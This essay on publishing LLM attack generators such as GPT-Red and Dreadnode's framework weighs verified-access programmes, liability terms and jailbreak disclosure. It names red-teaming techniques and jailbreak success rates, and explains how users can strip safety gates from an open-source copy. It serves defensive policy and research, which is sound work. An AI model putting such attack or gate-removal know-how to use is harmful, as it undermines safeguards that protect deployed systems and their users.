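A company can decide separately whether to publish the generator and the attacks it finds. It can publish the generator without its best attacks, or keep the generator private and publish some of the attacks.

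### OpenAI's reason for keeping GPT-Red internal

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to be malicious. In its announcement, OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from deployed models to keep those abilities away from attackers, while the deployed models still learn to resist its attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't release the model and is confident that no copycat would be as strong. The researchers had worked on it for more than a year with the computing resources of a very rich company.

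The cost of training matters because OpenAI has published an outline of the method. If anyone could repeat the training cheaply, keeping the model private would achieve little. The expense is probably a barrier for a lone criminal, but less of one for a government or another large AI company.

Individual attacks are harder to keep private than the model, because outsiders can find them independently. Outside researchers discovered GPT-Red's trick of imitating the target's reasoning without using GPT-Red, and told MIT Technology Review about their version. It was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open models. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found the trick before these researchers first wrote about it, but the article gives no evidence for this. Wallace and colleagues report that the attack works reliably on a wide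 range of models.

Restricting a generator therefore mostly gives defenders time. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company first offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations that secure important software so that they had a chance to fix vulnerabilities before similar models reached attackers. OpenAI used its own head start to train GPT-5.6, but that training didn't protect other developers' models, which may still be open to the same attacks.

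### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own tools, but they can't check how good GPT-Red is or reproduce OpenAI's figures for how well GPT-5.6 resists it.

OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that when it tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections. The 23% and 0.05% figures can both be correct because they come from different sets of attacks. But a customer can't tell which is closer to the risk in a particular product without seeing the attacks or having someone independent run them.

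Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that independent experts make a risk assessment more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI could get much of this benefit without releasing GPT-Red by letting an outside body choose the targets, watch GPT-Red attack them on OpenAI's computers and publish the results.

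This kind of access has some precedent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red teamers are more effective when they have deeper access to the company's systems. But they were testing Anthropic's models and safeguards, not checking claims about an attack generator.

### Dreadnode's case for publishing

Anyone can install Dreadnode's framework with a single command. Dheekonda and colleagues list more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods in it. Dheekonda, who also helped create Microsoft's open-source PyRIT, told Help Net Security that the techniques are already public. He thinks the larger risk is that defenders won't test their systems before real attackers do.

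He is largely right that the techniques are already public. Published papers describe TAP and Crescendo, and anyone can download PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo for free. Dreadnode adds a way to combine them with less skill and time. That helps criminals as well as testers, and Dheekonda accepts that easier access changes the threat.

The argument that defenders need to test first is weaker, because publication gives the tool to both sides on the same day. Attackers also have less to do than developers. Dreadnode's agent fully succeeded in 401 of its 674 attacks on Llama Scout, so a person who ran one of them at random would have had about a 60% chance of a full jailbreak. A developer would have to sort through hundreds of findings, repair the weaknesses and test again.

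Defenders do have some advantages. They can test a product before its release, nobody will close their account for attacking it, and one repair may stop many attacks. A small company with a customer-service chatbot can't use GPT-Red and may not qualify for a verified-access programme, so a public tool may be its only option.

The case for publishing a tool that combines known techniques is therefore fairly good. It is much weaker for a trained generator like GPT-Red, because such a generator can invent attacks and fit them to a new target, which is help an attacker couldn't get from reading papers.

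### Why a rule doesn't bind an edited copy

When a company hosts a generator, the gate runs on the company's computers, and the customer receives only what the gate approves. Someone who downloads an open-source version has the gate's code as well, and can change the list of approved targets or remove the check. Requiring a supervisor's digital signature doesn't solve this, because the user can also edit the code that verifies the signature. A licence can forbid such changes, but to enforce it the publisher first has to find out who made them.

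Rules are still worth including in an open-source tool because they can keep an honest tester from sending a mutant to the wrong address by mistake, even though they can't stop a user who means to do it.

A developer could also publish only part of the system. The public part might plan the tests, run them in a sandbox and judge the results, while a hosted service with its own gate writes the attacks. Anyone could edit the public part, but would still have to ask the service for attacks. This protection lasts only until a freely available model can write equally good attacks.

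Publishing a trained model's parameters is riskier than publishing the software around it. The checks that rejected GPT-Red's invalid attacks were part of its training system, so a copy of the model alone would come without them. The developer also couldn't recall the copies, whereas with a hosted service it could close an account as soon as it detected misuse.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

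Verified access lies between these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved users models with fewer restrictions on security work. A tester could use such a model to generate attacks, although the programmes don't include GPT-Red or a direct equivalent.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
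|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

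To get Red Team Access, a company with its own testers must prove that it runs a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. It must also show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

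This is better evidence than a claim of authorisation typed into a prompt, but some of it still relies on the applicant's word. For example, organisations attest that they carry out background checks. Reviewers also can't know in advance what an approved employee will do. Anthropic therefore bans some uses at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

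OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a general level for defensive work with GPT-5.5 and a more restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for uses such as authorised red teaming. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these levels may have changed. Reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion probably favours well-known organisations.

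Anthropic's programme also puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, because they can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include the offensive work allowed under Red Team Access. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that early access may give red teamers an unfair advantage over others in research or business.

The terms also make it hard to sell an attack generator built on these models. OpenAI prohibits participants from extending their access to customers. Anthropic approves some services in which the participant's staff use Claude and send the customer finished work, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt Claude themselves.

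Both programmes are for cybersecurity, so they might cover a test of whether an email assistant obeys a planted instruction, but they probably don't cover most jailbreak tests.

### Does approval protect the tester?

A provider can withdraw its approval of a tester. Anthropic may narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can suspend a business customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the safety of its services or its business.

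OpenAI's terms also place much of the legal risk on the customer. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved accounts and must cover OpenAI's costs if someone else brings a claim over a use that breaks the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A testing company could therefore face a large bill if a thief stole its access key and used it to attack a bank.

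*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed in 2024 that developers protect good-faith researchers from legal action and account suspension. Such a safe harbour wouldn't require the provider to approve each tester beforehand. OpenAI's terms for business customers allow authorised testing and responsible disclosure, but they don't rule out suing or suspending a tester who makes an honest mistake. OpenAI may offer such protection in another policy, so testers should check before they start.

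One organisation's protection for researchers doesn't bind other organisations. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research concerns criminal charges, so a model provider can still close a researcher's account. A provider's promise of protection wouldn't authorise an attack on another company's email assistant.

Bug bounty programmes give some researchers a clearer route, because the developer invites the attacks and pays for useful reports. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes one for jailbreaks that was open only to invited researchers. Other researchers had to rely on the ordinary rules. The programme ran until May 2025, when Anthropic moved the participants to a new one.

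### What to publish about an attack

Dheekonda and colleagues printed eight of their findings on Llama Scout and reproduced the model's harmful answers word for word, including malicious code and instructions for self-harm. According to a content warning, the purpose was to make the research reproducible and help others reduce such failures. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publication and had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the attacks.

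His argument that the techniques are already public doesn't justify printing the answers. A reader can misuse a harmful answer without running any attack, and a developer seldom needs the full text to understand the failure. Printing the answers also did little to help readers repeat the tests, because for at least three of the eight findings the paper leaves out the final message of the attack "for brevity".

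Telling Meta first would have had limited benefits, because Meta can't update the copies of an open model that people already have. But Meta could have warned companies that use Llama Scout, suggested filters and tested its next model against the attacks. Early notice is more valuable with a hosted model, because the developer can change the product for everyone at once.

OpenAI reported the weaknesses GPT-Red had found in the vending machine's agent, but announced the successful attack while new safeguards were still being tested. Wallace and colleagues also printed eight of GPT-Red's attacks on OpenAI's own models, each with an example of GPT-5.6 resisting it. At least two had worked on GPT-5.5, the previous model. GPT-5.6's resistance doesn't protect people who still use an older model, although an attacker would have to adapt these examples to a different task.

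Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its misuse, and they recommend controlled access and responsible disclosure. A researcher who finds a new attack should report it privately and agree on a publication date with the developer, so that the developer can't delay indefinitely. If the attack works on several companies' models, the researcher should warn all of them. Training a model to resist a strategy may take longer than fixing an ordinary software bug, and some versions of the attack may still work afterwards.

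Publishing only summary figures is safer, but it can hide mistakes. Readers could question Dreadnode's 85% success rate because the paper also gave the numbers of attacks, trials and full jailbreaks. A report can include such counts and describe each strategy in general terms without printing a working attack. The researcher can give the exact attacks to the developer and to an independent reviewer, who can check the claims.
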